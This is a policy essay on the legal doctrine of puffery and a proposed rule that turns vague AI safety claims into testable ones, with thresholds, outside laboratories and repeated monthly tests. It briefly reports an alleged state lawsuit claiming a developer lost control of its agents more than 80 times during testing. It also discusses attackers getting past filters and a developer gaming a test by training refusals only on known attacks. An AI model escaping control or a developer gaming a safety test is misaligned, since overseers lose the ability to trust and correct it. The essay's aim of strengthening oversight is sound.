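American courts use the term "puffery" for praise so general that no reasonable person would rely on it, and a company usually isn't liable for it. When Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza," a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the slogan by itself was only an opinion, because nobody can measure whether a pizza is better.

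Courts have applied the same reasoning to corporate promises of good behaviour. In 2019, another appeals court dismissed a suit by shareholders of the insurer Cigna, which had said it had policies and procedures for complying with the law. The court thought these statements were too generic for investors to rely on, and an AI developer's statement that "we take safety seriously" is at least as generic.

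In practice, courts applying the doctrine come close to testing whether a claim is falsifiable. They may excuse a company for making a claim that nothing could refute, even though Popper gave such claims no credit.

But vagueness doesn't always protect a company. In the pizza case, the appeals court found that the slogan became misleading when Papa John's ran it alongside specific claims about its sauce and dough, though Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that customers cared. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about statements to investors, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. Its example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By analogy, "we believe the risk is low" could mislead if the developer hadn't run any tests, or had run them and gotten unfavorable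 results.

California's consumer law covers statements that are true but likely to deceive, as the state's Supreme Court said in a 2002 case about Nike's statements on working conditions in its factories. SB 53 bans "misleading" statements as well as false ones, so a vague statement could still violate it.

California sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November 2026, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring people that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's caption cites the state's older laws on unfair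 competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

These are allegations, and OpenAI could answer that "strict control" is puffery. The state would then have to show that the phrase misled people given what OpenAI knew. Those 80 incidents matter because a general assurance is easier to challenge when the company had specific evidence against it. Florida has also sued OpenAI, alleging that it concealed serious risks of ChatGPT (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

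Even if both states win, a lawsuit is a slow remedy for vague claims. The state needs an incident, internal records and years in court to prove that a phrase misled people, and by then they have already relied on it. A regulator reviewing a safety case can instead decline to give the phrase any weight.

### A model rule

A regulator could do this with a rule like the following.

> A developer may rely on a claim about a safeguard only if, before testing starts, it states what counts as a failure, how many failures would refute the claim, which versions, users and period the claim covers, how it will be tested, who outside the company will do the measuring, and what the developer must do if the claim fails. The developer must show that a safeguard that fails twice as often as claimed would fail the test at least 90% of the time. It must also name the harm that the claim is evidence about,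 and any known routes to that harm that the test leaves out.

The rule's second sentence excludes claims that are precise but easy to satisfy, such as a promise that nobody will use the model to shut down a national power grid before the end of March. That promise would probably hold even with poor safeguards, so it fails the 90% condition and the developer can't rely on it.

A company that wants to release an AI assistant might write that its safeguards make the model "very hard to misuse" against power stations. The rule would require it to replace that phrase with wording like that in the middle column below.

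| Element | What the company commits to | Abuse it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | One account gets code that disables a standard test controller, in any number of conversations within a week | Saying that a successful attack wasn't really misuse | Attackers who use many accounts |
| Threshold | More than 30 successes in 20,000 listed attempts, or more than 10 in 5,000 new ones, refutes the claim that at most 1 in 1,000 succeed | Saying that low risk never meant no risk | A permitted rate that is too high |
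| Population | The least restricted version that any customer can use | Testing only the safest version | Stolen copies and use by the company's own staff |
| Period | Each of the six months after release, starting again after a major update | Relying on an old pass or one good week | Harm that appears later |
| Method | Listed attempts come from an agreed list, and the laboratory invents the new ones | Choosing feeble attacks | Attacks that the laboratory doesn't think of |
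| Measurer | A laboratory that the regulator picks and pays from a fund that all developers finance | Marking its own work | A laboratory without enough skill |
| Consequence | Within 24 hours, the company switches off coding help for unverified users until the model passes again | Missing the limit and carrying on | Harm done before the laboratory finishes counting |

Several elements work only in combination. A company can meet a threshold by picking easy attacks if the method isn't fixed, or by running good attacks on a version that few customers use if the population isn't specified. GovAI recommends that biological evaluations cover "trusted access" programmes, in which vetted customers get a less restricted model, because evaluators have paid less consistent attention to them. It also recommends linking each capability threshold to a named response, as the last row does for a safeguard.

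The six monthly tests catch models that a single test would often miss. If the assistant leaks at 1.5 times the permitted rate on the listed attacks, it has a 55% chance of passing in any one month, but only about a 3% chance of passing all six. Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. A model that leaked at exactly the permitted rate would have about an 8% chance of failing at least once in the six months, so a cautious company would aim well below the limit. That creates a safety margin without anyone having to argue about what is "appropriate".

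The outside evaluator is the hardest element to supply today. The EU Code already gives outside evaluators free access to models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and limits how long a company can delay their findings. But few organisations have the skills to do this work, and some of them depend on developers for income. The AI Office held a workshop on this problem, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the qualifications and independence evaluators need.

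### Objections to the rule

The assistant could pass its test every month while attackers use it to write emails that trick engineers into revealing their passwords. Because a narrow claim can come true and still miss the real danger, the rule makes the developer list the routes its test leaves out. If the company knows of five ways to attack a power station with its model and has tested two, the regulator can ask about the other three. The list can't include routes nobody has thought of, so reviewers would still need to read the rest of the safety case and look for more.

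False precision is a greater worry. An official who reads "1 in 1,000" might take it as the chance that someone blacks out a city, when it is only how often one laboratory gets past one set of filters. The 90% condition gives some protection because it also disqualifies numbers that nobody can test. A developer that puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10 million would have to present that claim as a judgement and give reasons for it.

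Developers might also respond to strict rules by telling the public less. This is fairly safe in California, where a company doesn't need approval and gains little by volunteering a precise claim. Where approval depends on the claim, a company that says nothing can't release its model. A regulator could further reduce companies' fear of being precise by treating a missed target differently from a concealed one. A company that reports 45 successes in a month and switches off the feature, as it promised, should face no penalty, while one that hides the result should face a large fine. SB 53 only partly does this, because its good-faith exception doesn't cover breaches of a company's framework.

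The model rule fixes what a claim has to contain but leaves its numbers open. Some researchers think it is too early for fixed standards, and according to the Code, the best methods for ensuring safety are still evolving. An attack list from early 2025, for example, would be a poor test of a model that can work alone for days. The regulator could let each attack list and threshold expire after six months, so that nobody has to defend an old one. Small companies may still struggle with the cost. If each attempt costs $2, a month of testing costs $50,000, which is a trivial expense for OpenAI but a serious one for a start-up with ten employees. The Code already lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways.

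The last objection is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. If the company knows the 20,000 listed attempts, it can train the model to refuse those and little else, so the laboratory also invents 5,000 new ones and counts them separately. Suppose 5 listed attempts and 25 new ones succeed. The total is 30 in 25,000, close enough to the permitted rate that luck could explain the difference. But the new attempts succeeded five times as often as the claim allows, so the company fails.

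Secret attacks don't remove the pressure on people, though. If a threshold can halt a product, the company has a reason to dispute every borderline successful attack with the laboratory, much as Anthropic's old policy created pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities. An outside evaluator can resist this pressure better than the company's own staff, provided the company can't replace the evaluator.

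### Testing, rivals and refusal

The regulator could ignore the developer's wording and test the model itself. The AI Office has this power and is asking experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations (European Commission's *Call for participants*). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, according to Martino Lena. Direct testing stops a developer from choosing its own claim, as Bob did to beat Alice's contract in the proofs. It also finds problems the developer didn't look for. But the regulator still has to decide what counts as a failure, so it needs most of the model rule. And it can't test for rare catastrophes any better than the developer can.

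Rival reviewers are more useful for the parts of a case that nobody can measure. A regulator could pay an outside team for each serious flaw it finds in the argument. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found such flaws without being paid. Competitors would know enough to do this work, but they would also profit from delaying a rival's release, and two companies that review each other every year may become lenient. Independent researchers have fewer of these motives, but they usually have less access.

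The easiest option is for the regulator to return any safety case that is too vague to assess, which takes a willingness to stay sceptical but no laboratory. This wouldn't stop developers from making precise promises that are easy to keep, and it would turn away some honest developers who don't yet have the data to be precise. A regulator could let those developers release to a small group of users while they collect it.

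These approaches take very different amounts of time and resources, so it makes sense for a regulator to use them in order. It can return a vague case in a day and test only the remaining claims in a laboratory. Rival reviewers can then concentrate on the steps that no test covers, such as whether a power station is safe if attempts to beat a filter succeed 1 time in 1,000.
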